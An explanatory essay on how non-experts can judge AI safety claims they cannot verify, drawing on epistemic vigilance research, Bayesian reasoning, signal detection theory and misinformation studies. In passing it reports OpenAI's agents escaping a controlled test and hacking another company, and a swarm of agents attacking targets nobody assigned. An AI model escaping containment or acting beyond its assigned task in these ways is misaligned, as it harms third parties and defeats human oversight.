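# How non-experts can judge AI safety claims they cannot verify

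## What is epistemic vigilance, and why do claims about AI safety call for it?

Epistemic vigilance is the set of checks people use to guard against misinformation from others. The psychologists and philosophers who set out the idea wrote mostly about ordinary communication, but people can use the same checks when they hear that an AI system is safe or dangerous, or soon will be. An AI safety claim is any public statement about the safety or danger of an AI system, a developer's conduct, or AI development as a whole. Hardly anyone who hears such a claim can test it, whether it is a warning that a risk is serious or an assurance that the risk is small or under control.

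In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, disclosed that its AI agents (programs that use an AI model to carry out long tasks on their own) had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems, and that neither company had known at first. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* covers the episode in one sentence. To verify that sentence, a reader would need the models, the test environment and both companies' logs. She would also need the time to go through the records and the skill to tell whether an agent had broken out or somebody had connected it to the internet by mistake. A computer scientist at a university may have the skill, but she has no more access than anybody else.

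Access alone would not help non-experts much either. In a paper discussed below, the philosopher John Hardwig quotes a passage by Michael Polanyi and Harry Prosch about a layman who gets the use of an observatory. The layman would not know how to work the instruments, and if his observation contradicted the astronomers', he could rightly assume that the mistake was his. An amateur who reran OpenAI's test at home and saw no escape could rightly assume the same.

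### Asking what is true and asking whom to believe

Researchers who study how the public deals with science distinguish between judging whether a claim is true (firsthand evaluation) and judging whom to believe about it (secondhand evaluation). *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age*, which introduces a questionnaire on how far laypeople trust an expert, presents secondhand evaluation as an alternative for people who lack the specialised knowledge to judge the claim itself.

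A German article, *Informed trust in science*, discusses the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19. Citizens wanted to know whether the vaccines could have long-term effects on their genes, and scientists agreed that the vaccines could not. But a citizen who tried to reason it through herself soon met the reasonable-sounding question of how anyone could rule that out for such a new vaccine. The question suggested the wrong answer, and she could not have known this from the question alone. The article concludes that citizens ultimately have to treat such matters as a question of trust. That seems right for the core of a technical claim, but it goes a little too far, since a layperson can catch a speaker in a contradiction without training in genetics.

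*Third-hand evaluation of science-related information* (2025), a position paper on science education, notes that teachers have historically emphasised firsthand evaluation and have only recently given more emphasis to secondhand evaluation. It also proposes a third kind, directed at the people who receive the information.

People who judge a claim by their trust in its source can go badly wrong. A commentary in IPS Journal argues that most people cannot assess safety claims about machine learning, just as they cannot assess the methods of a vaccine trial, so they rely on their confidence in institutions instead. It reports that by 2020 only 27% of Americans believed genetically modified food was safe, compared with roughly 88% of the scientists in a survey by the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The commentary blames a parallel fall in vaccine confidence on lost trust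 in institutions more than on any new evidence, though it offers little support for this explanation. The food figures still show how far public opinion can differ from expert opinion.

### Why relying on experts can be rational

Hardwig (1985) argues in *Epistemic Dependence* that thinking for themselves on every question makes people's beliefs worse, so advising them to do it may not be a good response to that drift.

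Suppose person A has evidence for a proposition *p*. Person B has none, but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe *p*, because B has grounds for thinking that A carried out the necessary inquiry. Hardwig argues that B's belief in *p* is then rational, even if B could never carry out the inquiry, could not judge its quality and might not understand its results. He gives his own belief in relativity physics as an example, since he cannot read the books that support it.

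In a complex culture, he says, other people always know far more that bears on a person's beliefs than that person could ever learn. If beliefs based on authority were irrational, it would follow, strangely, that people become less rational as their culture learns more. A person who insisted on full independence would end up with beliefs that are "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested".

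Hardwig admits that a layperson can do little to check an expert. She may expose a few quacks by asking the right questions, but "only the more obvious ones". She can ask other experts for a ranking, as patients ask their doctor about cardiologists, but then she has to trust one expert's judgment of another. If she has no way of finding out who the experts are, she cannot rationally defer to them. Hardwig calls the practical problem of picking out the best experts "often excruciating", and his only advice to patients whose doctors disagree is not to make their own diagnosis.

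People following a dispute about AI are often in that patient's position, and some of the questions they face are ones on which expertise may not help much. Hardwig counts someone as an expert for having done sustained inquiry, whether or not the resulting views are true. He says an expert's view is better than a layperson's whenever such inquiry is both necessary and effective for settling the question. Inquiry can clearly settle whether OpenAI's agents left their test environment, but it is much less clear that years of study make anyone good at predicting whether AI will wipe out humanity within ten years. Hardwig's argument still gives some reason to listen to people who have studied that second question, but far less reason to adopt their probability estimates.

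### How vigilance differs from distrust

Hardwig's formula covers what A knows, but not whether A is telling B the truth. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) begins with that question.

Sperber and colleagues argue that other people are wrong no more often than we are and know things that we don't, so if error were the only danger, even blind reliance on them could be beneficial. But listeners want information that is true and relevant, while speakers want to produce some effect in the listener and do best by saying whatever is most likely to produce it, true or false. (A footnote adds that, all else being equal, the truth is easier to manage, which gives honesty a slight advantage.) If listeners had no defence against this, communication could do them more harm than good, and they would have reason to stop listening. Sperber and colleagues take the fact that people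 still listen as a sign that listeners adjust their trust well enough for communication to benefit both sides on average, and they infer that the ability to communicate and the ability to be vigilant evolved together.

This account is more a research programme than a demonstrated theory. Its proponents write that they aim to draw many assumptions together without arguing for each in detail. Even if people benefit from communication on average, they may still judge claims poorly on an unfamiliar topic. Experiments are needed to measure how well people tell good claims from bad.

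Vigilance, as Sperber and colleagues use the word, is the opposite of blind trust, so a person can be vigilant and trusting at once. They compare it with walking down a crowded street. Everyone there risks a collision, accidental or deliberate, yet people walk without worry because each of them monitors where the others are heading, mostly without noticing, and pays closer attention when someone lurches. Their trust in each other depends largely on this monitoring. Similarly, to work out what a speaker means, a listener has to treat the sentence, for the moment, as something she might come to believe. She then accepts it only if her vigilance turns up no reason for doubt.

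Epistemic vigilance can be directed at the source, to decide whom to believe, or at the content, to decide what to believe. A speaker who lays out a logical argument wants the audience to accept the conclusion because it follows from the premises, regardless of her reputation. A speaker who reports what she saw in a laboratory is asking the audience to take her word. Most AI safety claims reach the public as reports of this kind, even when they include arguments.

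A reliable source needs what Sperber and colleagues call competence and benevolence. She must have genuine information and intend to share it with this particular audience. Both can vary with the topic and the occasion. Their example is Joan, whom one can generally trust on Japanese prints, "but less so when she is selling one herself". A company that reports on the safety of its own product is in a similar position, because it knows the product as well as anyone but has more to gain than most from a good report.

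Americans seem wary of AI companies. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% support independent safety standards for them. 최's *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"…트럼프 '자율 규제'와 온도 차* reports that 74% of the poll's 1,202 adults, surveyed between September 24 and 27, said they do not trust the leaders of these companies. Other September polls had similar results, including a CBS News/YouGov survey in which people tended not to expect the companies to manage AI responsibly by themselves (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026).

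A figure like 74% measures a general attitude, though, and cannot distinguish a vigilant public from a merely suspicious one. AI executives give warnings as well as assurances. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, has called for slower development of the most powerful models. A respondent who disbelieved everything AI executives say would have to dismiss such warnings too. Yet in the Quinnipiac poll 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and close to 80% favoured slowing or pausing development to understand the risks. Many respondents must therefore distrust the executives but share some of their stated worries. The percentages don't show whether these respondents weighed claims one at a time or simply dislike both the companies and the technology.

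### Five kinds of safety claim

How easily a claim can be checked depends a good deal on what kind of claim it is, because within weeks events may show whether one claim is true, while another may never be settled.

A test result describes what a system did under stated conditions. For instance, a model might have refused 98 of 100 requests for help with a cyberattack. Anyone who has the model and the list of requests can repeat the test in days, so a false result may soon be exposed if the developer lets outsiders try. Someone who uses the result to predict how the model will behave outside the test is making a separate claim.

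OpenAI says in its disclosure that it did not know at first what its agents had done. Logs, emails and witnesses can settle claims like this about a company's past conduct, but the company holds most of that evidence. Investigations or leaks settle some of these claims within months, but others are never settled.

A developer might say that a model is safe to release with its present safeguards. One serious incident the next day can refute that assurance more decisively than anything can confirm it. A year without a known incident makes it more believable, but harm may have gone unnoticed, as the break-in by OpenAI's agents did at first.

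The reverse is true of a warning about a present system. The Straits Times writes that AI appears to pose significant risks to cybersecurity, and cites OpenAI's escaped agents. An incident like that can quickly confirm a warning. A period without incidents does little to refute one, since the speaker can reply, sometimes correctly, that the safeguards held or that no attacker has tried yet.

Forecasts vary the most in how easily the public can check them. If someone predicts that a model will pass a certain exam by December, everyone will know in January whether it did. But in September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, said there was a more than 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within the next decade. Humanity's survival to 2036 would be consistent with his forecast, which allowed for a nearly 90% chance of survival, and if humanity is wiped out, nobody will be left to check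 it. Partial evidence may well turn up along the way, but there is no date on which the public will find out whether "more than 10%" was right.

People can build a track record on test results and short-range predictions, but nobody has one on predicting human extinction. A listener judging a speaker therefore has to decide how far accuracy on the first kind of question carries over to the second.

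### How much a statement should count

A listener who can neither test a claim nor wait to see what happens can still ask how much evidence the speaker's statement provides. The standard measure of this in probability theory is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the speaker would be to make the claim if it were true than if it were false.

likelihood ratio = P(statement | claim true) / P(statement | claim false)

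The listener starts with prior odds, her odds on the claim before she heard the statement. Bayes' rule then gives her the odds she should hold afterwards:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 1 in 5 chance that a new model has a dangerous flaw, which is odds of 1 to 4. A researcher then warns that it has one. She thinks the researcher would give this warning 90% of the time if the flaw were real and 30% of the time if it were not. The ratio of these two figures is 3, so her odds triple to 3 to 4, and the probability rises from 20% to about 43%. If the warning had come from someone who warns about every new model, the ratio would have been 1 and she should have stayed at 20%. An assurance from a press office that would call any model safe should also leave her estimate unchanged.

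A speaker's competence and benevolence both affect this ratio. A speaker who has no idea whether the flaw exists is equally likely to give the warning whether or not it does, so the ratio falls to 1. A speaker who knows there is no flaw but gains from alarm is more likely to give a false warning, which raises the bottom number and lowers the ratio. By this measure, an expert's word is evidence for *p* whenever the ratio is above 1. Hardwig denied that B's reasons are evidence for *p*, though he granted that the dispute depends on how one defines evidence.

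In practice nobody knows these probabilities, so any listener would have to guess them, and the 90% and 30% above are guesses too. The rule is still useful because it makes the listener consider whether the speaker would have said the same thing even if it were false. It also explains a common kind of disagreement. Two listeners can agree on the ratio of 3 for the researcher's claim and still reach very different conclusions about the model, because they started with different probabilities. Someone who began at 1 in 100, for example, ends up at only about 3 in 100.

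## How well do people tell reliable claims from unreliable ones?

Sperber and colleagues inferred that people must adjust their trust fairly well on average, because human communication has survived. Other researchers have drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from experiments in which people seemed to believe whatever they read, at least briefly.

### Do people believe first and check later?

In a well-known 1990 experiment, the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues told participants that they would be learning Hopi words. The participants read sentences such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed shortly by the signal TRUE or FALSE. On some trials, the experimenters distracted them during the signal. Gilbert's team reasoned that if people accept a sentence automatically and reject it only in a second step, a distraction at that moment should stop them from rejecting it. The participants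 did later tend to remember false sentences as true if they had been distracted, and Gilbert concluded that people are trusting by default.

Sperber and colleagues object that the participants had no reason to care, because nothing follows from learning that a Monishna isn't a star. Someone who overhears a radio comment about a sport she never follows might likewise guess that it is true, if she had to guess, simply because somebody asserted it. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) ran a similar experiment with sentences that are informative even when known to be false, such as "Patrick is a good father", and did not find automatic acceptance.

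There is also evidence that people start checking claims while they are still reading. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (Kubsch, 2026) cites experiments in which readers slowed down at claims that contradicted what they knew, even when the task required them to ignore the contradiction. But readers can only notice a contradiction if they already know something about the subject. Most people probably know too little to question an AI test score half-heard on the news, and they might well remember it as true without ever having considered it.

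Hugo Mercier, a psychologist who co-wrote *Epistemic Vigilance*, goes much further in his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He argues that people's mistakes come mostly from doubting too much. They give too little weight to other people's advice, and most propaganda and advertising changes few minds. False rumours do spread, but he thinks they do so mostly among people whose existing views they suit, and that few of those people act on them.

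Research on lie detection gives some evidence against this view. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, Bond and DePaulo (2006) pooled experiments in which more than 24,000 people judged whether somebody was lying, without special equipment or training. The participants were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They correctly identified 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, so they tended to believe what they were told.

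The philosophy papers *In Defence of Gullibility* (Michaelian, 2010) and *Against Credibility* (Shieber, 2012) had already used findings of this kind to argue that listeners don't need to monitor speakers before they can reasonably believe them. If listeners can barely tell liars from honest speakers, their monitoring can't be what makes testimony reliable. Michaelian argues instead that testimony is reliable largely because speakers are mostly honest.

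Mercier argues that the lie-detection experiments test the wrong skill. Participants typically watched a stranger and had little to go on except the stranger's manner, which he agrees is a poor guide. In ordinary life, he says, people catch lies by comparing them with what they know or by asking what the speaker stands to gain. This is a good answer, but it implies that vigilance depends on listeners having background knowledge or knowing something about the speaker's interests. A layperson who watches an AI executive describe an unreleased model on television may know what the executive stands to gain, but she is nearly as badly off as the experiments' participants when she judges the technical content.

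### Discrimination and threshold

Part of the dispute comes from the word "gullible", which can describe someone who can't tell true claims from false ones or someone who can but believes too much anyway. Signal detection theory, a statistical method for studying decisions under uncertainty, separately measures people's discrimination, which is how well they tell true claims from false ones, and their threshold, which is how convincing a claim must seem before they accept it.

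In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) explain the model with two overlapping bell curves, which show how believable true and false claims seem to a listener. True claims seem more believable on average, but some falsehoods sound convincing and some truths sound absurd. The listener accepts every claim that seems more believable than a certain level, which is her threshold. She can discriminate better the further apart the curves are, and if they coincide she can only guess, wherever she sets her threshold.

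The usual measure of discrimination, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two curves in standard deviations:

d′ = z(share of true claims accepted) − z(share of false claims accepted)

Here z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes about 1.28. The formula assumes both curves have the same width.

Suppose reader A accepts 90% of true claims and 40% of false ones, while reader B accepts 60% of true claims and 10% of false ones. A looks gullible and B looks careful. But d′ is 1.28 + 0.25 for A and 0.25 + 1.28 for B, or about 1.53 in both cases. They are equally good at telling true from false, and B has simply set a higher threshold. (The people in the lie-detection experiments accepted 61% of truths and 53% of lies, which works out at a d′ of only about 0.2.)

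Whether reader A or reader B makes fewer mistakes depends on what share of the claims they read are true. A rejects 10% of true claims and accepts 40% of false ones, while B rejects 40% of true claims and accepts 10% of false ones. If 900 of 1,000 claims are true, A makes 130 errors (90 true claims rejected and 40 false ones accepted) and B makes 370 (360 true claims rejected and 10 false ones accepted). If half are true, each makes 250 errors. If only 100 are true, A makes 370 errors and B makes 130.

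Errors also differ in how much harm they do. A listener who wants to keep the expected harm low should accept a claim when

likelihood ratio > (cost of accepting it if false / cost of rejecting it if true) ÷ prior odds

Suppose she thinks that four in five assurances about new models are true, which is prior odds of 4 to 1, and that relying on a false assurance would be ten times as bad as doubting a true one. She should then accept an assurance only if its likelihood ratio is above 10 ÷ 4, or 2.5. Now suppose she thinks one warning in five is true, and that ignoring a true warning would be ten times as bad as heeding a false one. She should then accept a warning if its ratio is above 0.1 ÷ 0.25, or 0.4. Even a worthless warning has a ratio of 1, so on these figures she had reason to take precautions before hearing any warning. "Accepting" a claim here means acting on it, and she may act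 on a warning that she thinks is probably false. So a reasonable person can treat assurances roughly as B would and warnings roughly as A would without being inconsistent.

### What experiments with news headlines show

The largest body of evidence on how people judge public claims comes from experiments with news. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 303 results from 67 articles. The articles covered 194,438 participants in 40 countries, although 34% came from the United States and 54% from Europe. In nearly all the experiments, each participant rated the accuracy of real headlines, some true and others that fact-checkers had found to be false.

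On average, people rated the true news as more accurate than the false news by 1.12 standard deviations, which is a large effect. True news got the higher rating in 298 of the 303 results. People also leaned towards doubt, in that their ratings of true news fell short of full belief by 0.32 standard deviations more than their ratings of false news fell short of full disbelief. Pfänder and Altay had individual ratings for 22 of the articles. In those, about 80% of participants rated true news above false news, and 59% leaned towards doubt.

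These results favour Mercier over Gilbert, and Pfänder and Altay suggest why people should be better at judging news than at detecting lies. False news tends to be more sensational and more politically slanted than true news, and it often comes from outlets that people already rightly distrust. The cues in a liar's face and voice are much less reliable.

Politics affected how readily people believed headlines. They told true from false about equally well whether the headlines suited their own side or the other. They showed no clear bias towards belief or disbelief when headlines suited their own side, but were markedly too sceptical of those that suited the other. If AI becomes a partisan subject, people may similarly reject claims from the other side, whether true or false.

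Whether people lean towards doubt depends on how researchers choose the headlines. In most of the experiments, the false items were stories that fact-checkers had already debunked. In three of the papers, researchers instead collected headlines automatically as news outlets published them, and either they or fact-checkers rated them soon afterwards. The 10,170 participants in these papers, all in the United States, were worse at telling true headlines from false ones than the average in the meta-analysis, and they erred towards belief. AI safety claims also usually reach the public before anyone has checked them, so these three papers may be the better guide.

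In *Fighting Misinformation or Fighting for Information?*, Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022) argue that doubting too much does more harm than believing too much, because most of the news people see is true. In their simulations, a small rise in the acceptance of reliable news did more good than a large fall in the acceptance of false news. For example, suppose that 95 of every 100 stories are true, and that a reader believes 60% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones. She would make 1.5 fewer errors per 100 stories if she believed none of the false ones, and 1.9 fewer if she instead believed 62% of the true ones.

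This argument probably doesn't carry over to AI safety claims. Nobody has measured what share of them are true, and nobody could for long-range forecasts. Experts also contradict each other on disputed questions. If one says that a model is dangerous and another says that it isn't, at most one of them is right, so a listener who hears both sides equally often is hearing claims of which at most half are true. In that situation, A's trusting habits bring no advantage over B's.

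There are further reasons to expect people to do worse with technical claims than with headlines. Pfänder and Altay found no clear difference between topics, which is mildly encouraging, but somebody had been able to verify every headline they used. Many readers would also have known something about the politicians or diseases involved. Few people know anything about how an AI developer tests its models, so fewer false claims will strike them as odd.

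Sensational content is a useful warning sign in ordinary news, but it can lead people to reject true claims about AI. A headline about AI agents escaping a test and hacking another company would have sounded invented in 2024, but by OpenAI's own account this happened in 2026. An outlet's reputation also helps less, because respectable newspapers usually report accurately what people said, whether it was a warning or an assurance. The headline experiments are good evidence against the idea that the public will believe anything, but they don't measure how well the public judges claims about AI.

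Pfänder and Altay acknowledge that being in an experiment may also have improved people's performance. Participants who have to rate a headline for accuracy are thinking about accuracy, while people scrolling on their phones may not be.

### Does training help?

Researchers have tried to teach people lateral reading, which means leaving a web page to look up its publisher in other sources. The education researchers Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew developed the method by observing professional fact-checkers (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, *Judging a text by its author*, 2025). It is meant to replace close study of the page itself, because a lobby group's page might be well written. Civic Online Reasoning, a school programme launched in 2018, taught students "to vet the messenger" rather than fixate on the message, according to its makers (DLN News, 2025).

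*Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment in one American school district. Final-year high school students who took six lessons on evaluating online sources improved more than students who had ordinary lessons. Fendt and colleagues combined 64 controlled experiments on lateral reading and three older ways of teaching people to judge sources. Training raised scores by 0.42 standard deviations on average, with the largest effects for lateral reading. But the results varied so widely that the effect in a new experiment could plausibly be anything from a small harm (−0.33) to a very large benefit (1.17).

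Most of these programmes ran in schools and universities, but *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* (2026) tested short lessons on adults in general, with a nationally representative sample of 2,666 people in Germany. Some learned lateral reading to tell trustworthy news outlets from untrustworthy ones, and others learned to search online for evidence about a specific claim. Both groups improved slightly, though not all the gains were distinguishable from zero. Two weeks later all the groups had improved, including the control group, and the trained groups no longer had a detectable lead.

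In the German trial, the lesson on lateral reading mainly lowered people's trust in untrustworthy sources, while the lesson on searching raised their trust in trustworthy ones. Neither lesson made people's judgments worse.

For AI claims, lateral reading should help most when the speaker is unfamiliar. If an institute with a scholarly name publishes an alarming or reassuring report, a few minutes of searching may reveal who funds it. Searching is less informative for OpenAI, which is well known to sell AI, and a search for its latest safety claim may return little besides news stories that repeat the announcement.

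Online games are the other popular kind of training. In *Bad News*, the best known, the player poses as a producer of fake news and gains followers using six techniques, including emotional language, conspiracy theories and attacks on opponents. Its designers call this inoculation because a small dose of manipulation is supposed to protect the player against later manipulation, as a vaccine protects against disease. More than a million people have played it.

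Early experiments found that players rated fake news as less reliable after the game, but people who had only become more suspicious of everything would give the same ratings. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed five published studies of *Bad News* and a similar game about COVID-19, *Go Viral!*, to test whether players had become better at telling true items from false ones or only more suspicious. They measured discrimination by the "area under the curve", which is 0.5 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who rates every true item above every false one. In a typical experiment, it rose from 0.73 before *Bad News* to 0.75 afterwards, a change too small to distinguish from chance, while a measure of suspicion rose from 0.07 to 0.24 on a scale from −1 to 1. Neither measure changed significantly in a comparison group that played Tetris. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham conclude that where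 the true and false items were comparable, the games made players more suspicious but did not improve discrimination.

Researchers can miss this even when they do ask about true news. They often subtract the average rating of false items from the average rating of true ones, but Higham and his co-authors have since argued that this difference also depends on the threshold. For example, Reader A accepts 90% of true claims and 40% of false ones, a gap of 50 percentage points. If she raised her threshold halfway towards B's, she would accept about 78% and 22%, and the gap would grow to 56 points. She would look more discerning, but her d′ would still be 1.53, so she would be no better at telling true claims from false ones.

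The results of two later experiments are consistent with the reanalysis. Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023), in *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, ran four replications with 353 Canadian students in total and included more true items than the original study. After the game, belief in false tweets fell by 0.58 standard deviations and belief in true tweets fell by 0.51.

The most impressive positive result came from an Indian experiment with 1,002 participants, in which discrimination improved by 0.45 standard deviations after they played the Bad News game. Everyone rated one set of headlines before the game and a second set afterwards, so the second set may simply have been easier. In *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham gave the same headlines to 150 Indian participants but swapped the order of the sets for about half of them. They found no significant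 change in discrimination or in threshold.

Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026) replied with *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, which applied the same general method to 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. They report that both games and short videos consistently improved discrimination without making people more suspicious overall. One of them, Sander van der Linden, helped create *Bad News*, which is a reason to want an independent check but not evidence of a mistake. Higham also has a stake, because he co-wrote most of the criticism.

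The larger sample counts in favour of Simchon and colleagues, but adding experiments doesn't remove a flaw that many of them share. Seabrooke and colleagues point out that in the biggest early study, the researchers had made up the false headlines, whereas the true ones had been widely reported and players rated the true ones near the top of the scale from the start. Any fall in belief in the false headlines would then look like better discrimination. Such training probably improves discrimination a little, and its effect on the threshold probably varies with the game and the test. Feedback after the game may matter too. In one experiment that Seabrooke and colleagues review, 882 people took part and players also got feedback on their judgments. Discrimination improved by 0.19 standard deviations, and the players became slightly less suspicious.

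Even if the games work as Simchon and colleagues say, they may not help much with AI safety claims. The games train players to notice emotional language and talk of conspiracies. A misleading assurance in a company's technical report would probably contain neither, while a sincere warning that AI could kill everyone would almost inevitably sound emotional. A player who relied strictly on these cues might accept the assurance and reject the warning.

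### Matching scrutiny to the evidence

Kubsch proposes that training should instead aim for what he calls calibrated vigilance, which means examining a claim in proportion to how unreliable it is likely to be. Someone who examines too little adopts the source's errors, and someone who examines everything loses the benefit of having a source. Kubsch writes about people who use AI systems to learn science, but the idea also applies to human speakers. He borrows the distinction between discrimination and threshold, arguing that discrimination depends on what a person already knows, while the threshold depends on whether she acts on her doubts when a fluent, confident answer pushes her to ignore them.

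If Kubsch is right, a general lesson in scepticism can do little to help people tell reliable claims from unreliable ones, because a person who knows nothing about a subject has nothing to compare a claim with. But she doesn't need to be an expert. Someone who has learned that a safety test covers only the behaviour its designers thought to test for can see that "the model passed all our tests" is a weaker claim than "the model is safe".

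Kubsch also judges calibration by the evidence a person has, not by whether the claim is true. By his standard, a reader who believes a false claim is well calibrated if nothing she knows counts against it. Believing a true claim because it sounded confident is poor calibration. This is a fair way to assess readers, since they cannot be expected to use information they lack. But even a public that was perfectly calibrated by this standard could believe a developer's false assurance if the developer had withheld the contrary evidence.

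The account is mostly theory so far. Kubsch says that existing evidence supports the link between how deeply people process a claim and what they learn from it, but that the idea of vigilance as a measurable disposition has not been tested. He adds that it is hard to test because asking people to rate a claim's accuracy prompts the check that the experimenter wants to observe.

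## What can a non-expert check in the claim itself?

People have to use some of their own beliefs to understand a claim, so they already have something to compare it with. Sperber and colleagues base their account of vigilance towards content on this fact.

### How coherence checking works

To understand a sentence, a listener recalls a little of what she knows about its subject and works out what follows from the two together. Sometimes the result is a contradiction. Sperber and colleagues call this mechanism coherence checking and describe it as "imperfect but cost-effective". It takes little effort because the listener needed to recall those beliefs anyway, but it covers only the few that came to mind.

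When a claim conflicts with a reader's own belief, her response depends on how much she trusts the source and how sure she is of the belief. If a drunk in the street tells her there is a white elephant around the corner, she rejects the claim. If she thought Gil was in his early twenties and he tells her he is 29, she corrects her belief. If she was confident in both the source and the belief, she has to become less confident in one of them, and it may not be obvious which. Sperber and colleagues expect people to make the smallest change that restores coherence.

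When a claim conflicts with what a listener already believes, the smallest change that makes her beliefs consistent again can be the wrong one. Suppose she firmly believes that computer programs do only what somebody tells them to do, and then hears that OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked another company. She will find it easier to decide that the journalist exaggerated than to rethink what programs can do. A listener who held the same belief loosely would drop it and accept the report. Both have checked the claim for coherence, but the first ends up wrong because her belief was out of date.

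When neither option is clearly better, the listener has to think it through. Mercier and Sperber argue that the main function of reasoning is to persuade other people and to judge their attempts to persuade us. They therefore expect people to be biased when they look for their own arguments but careful when they assess other people's. *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2016) supports this. Participants solved reasoning problems, wrote down their arguments, and later assessed arguments supposedly written by other participants. One of these was their own, and more than half of those who didn't notice rejected it. They were more likely to reject it when it supported a wrong answer.

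If this holds outside the laboratory, a layperson will be better at judging other people's arguments about AI than at developing her own theory. She should learn most from opponents who answer each other's points. Sperber and colleagues warn that when everyone in a group agrees, nobody checks the arguments and views tend to become more extreme. But unlike a logic puzzle, which contains everything needed to solve it, an argument about AI usually has at least one premise she cannot assess. She can largely avoid that problem by comparing public documents with each other.

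### Comparing a headline with its source

In September 2026, OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑6 Astra*, gives a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in its opening lines. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, all of which humans can solve. It measures ability rather than safety, but people who warn about AI often rely on scores like this one.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI-3 test, published two scores for Astra on the same day. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other. A harness is the software that connects a model to the test's games. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry notes forward from one step to the next. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves Astra's hidden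 reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

The harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. At the maximum reasoning setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter (the 99.9% came from a lower setting). With the adapter and reasoning set to "none", it still scored 96.7%.

The comparison that spread online set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, while Astra's came from a different one. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made the same comparison. When both models use the Standard harness, Astra's lead shrinks from 92 percentage points to 55. Astra's score is still about eight times Sol's, so dismissing the whole story as hype would have been a worse mistake than believing the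 headline.

Both scores are true. ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the fair comparison between companies, while the adapter score measures how well a model does with the tools its maker built for it. Someone asking how capable Astra could be in real use may care more about the higher score. ARC Prize also says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI (artificial general intelligence), which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It notes that the games have fixed rules and goals, unlike most of the real world.

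A reader can make these checks without a laboratory. The software developer Simon Willison reported both scores and both harnesses on his blog after reading ARC Prize's post. Comparing documents closely also turns up smaller errors. OpenAI's English announcement quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, who says that Astra beat "our human action-efficiency baseline" on 96% of levels. The Japanese edition changes "our" to "OpenAI's", which makes it look as if OpenAI set the baseline. ARC Prize set it by testing about 500 members of the public. The quotation also leaves out that the 96% came from the adapter.

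News reports can go wrong in the same way. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* describes a misbehaving agent in a "joint project" between OpenAI and Hugging Face, but Hugging Face was the company that OpenAI's agents hacked. The article is about *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), which instead describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack.

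A comparison like this shows only whether a report matches its source. ARC Prize ran the tests, and the reader still has to take its word for the results.

### Comparing a promise with later policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first issued in 2023, sets out what the company will do as its models become more capable. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless the company could be certain the model would be safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company has dropped this pledge. The change came with version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24. One executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

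The new policy keeps a weaker provision for delays. According to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy*, Anthropic would consider a delay if it had a "significant lead" over competitors, or strong evidence that all of them were taking robust safety measures. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* adds that the company now publishes a list of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments, and promises a report on risks every three to six months.

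Anyone who reads both versions can see that the pledge is gone, but it is less clear whether Anthropic broke a promise. Holden Karnofsky, who works there but was giving his own views, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy, and that the text had warned that key commitments might be dropped if other developers did not make similar ones. He also grants that readers could easily get the impression that the pledge was binding. The comparison therefore shows that Anthropic withdrew the pledge and that it had been weaker than it sounded. A reader could have discovered that weakness before 2026 by looking for the clause on amendments.

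The same habit helps with newer promises. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. The promise depends entirely on what the company believes, so it is hard to imagine an event that would show outsiders Anthropic had broken it.

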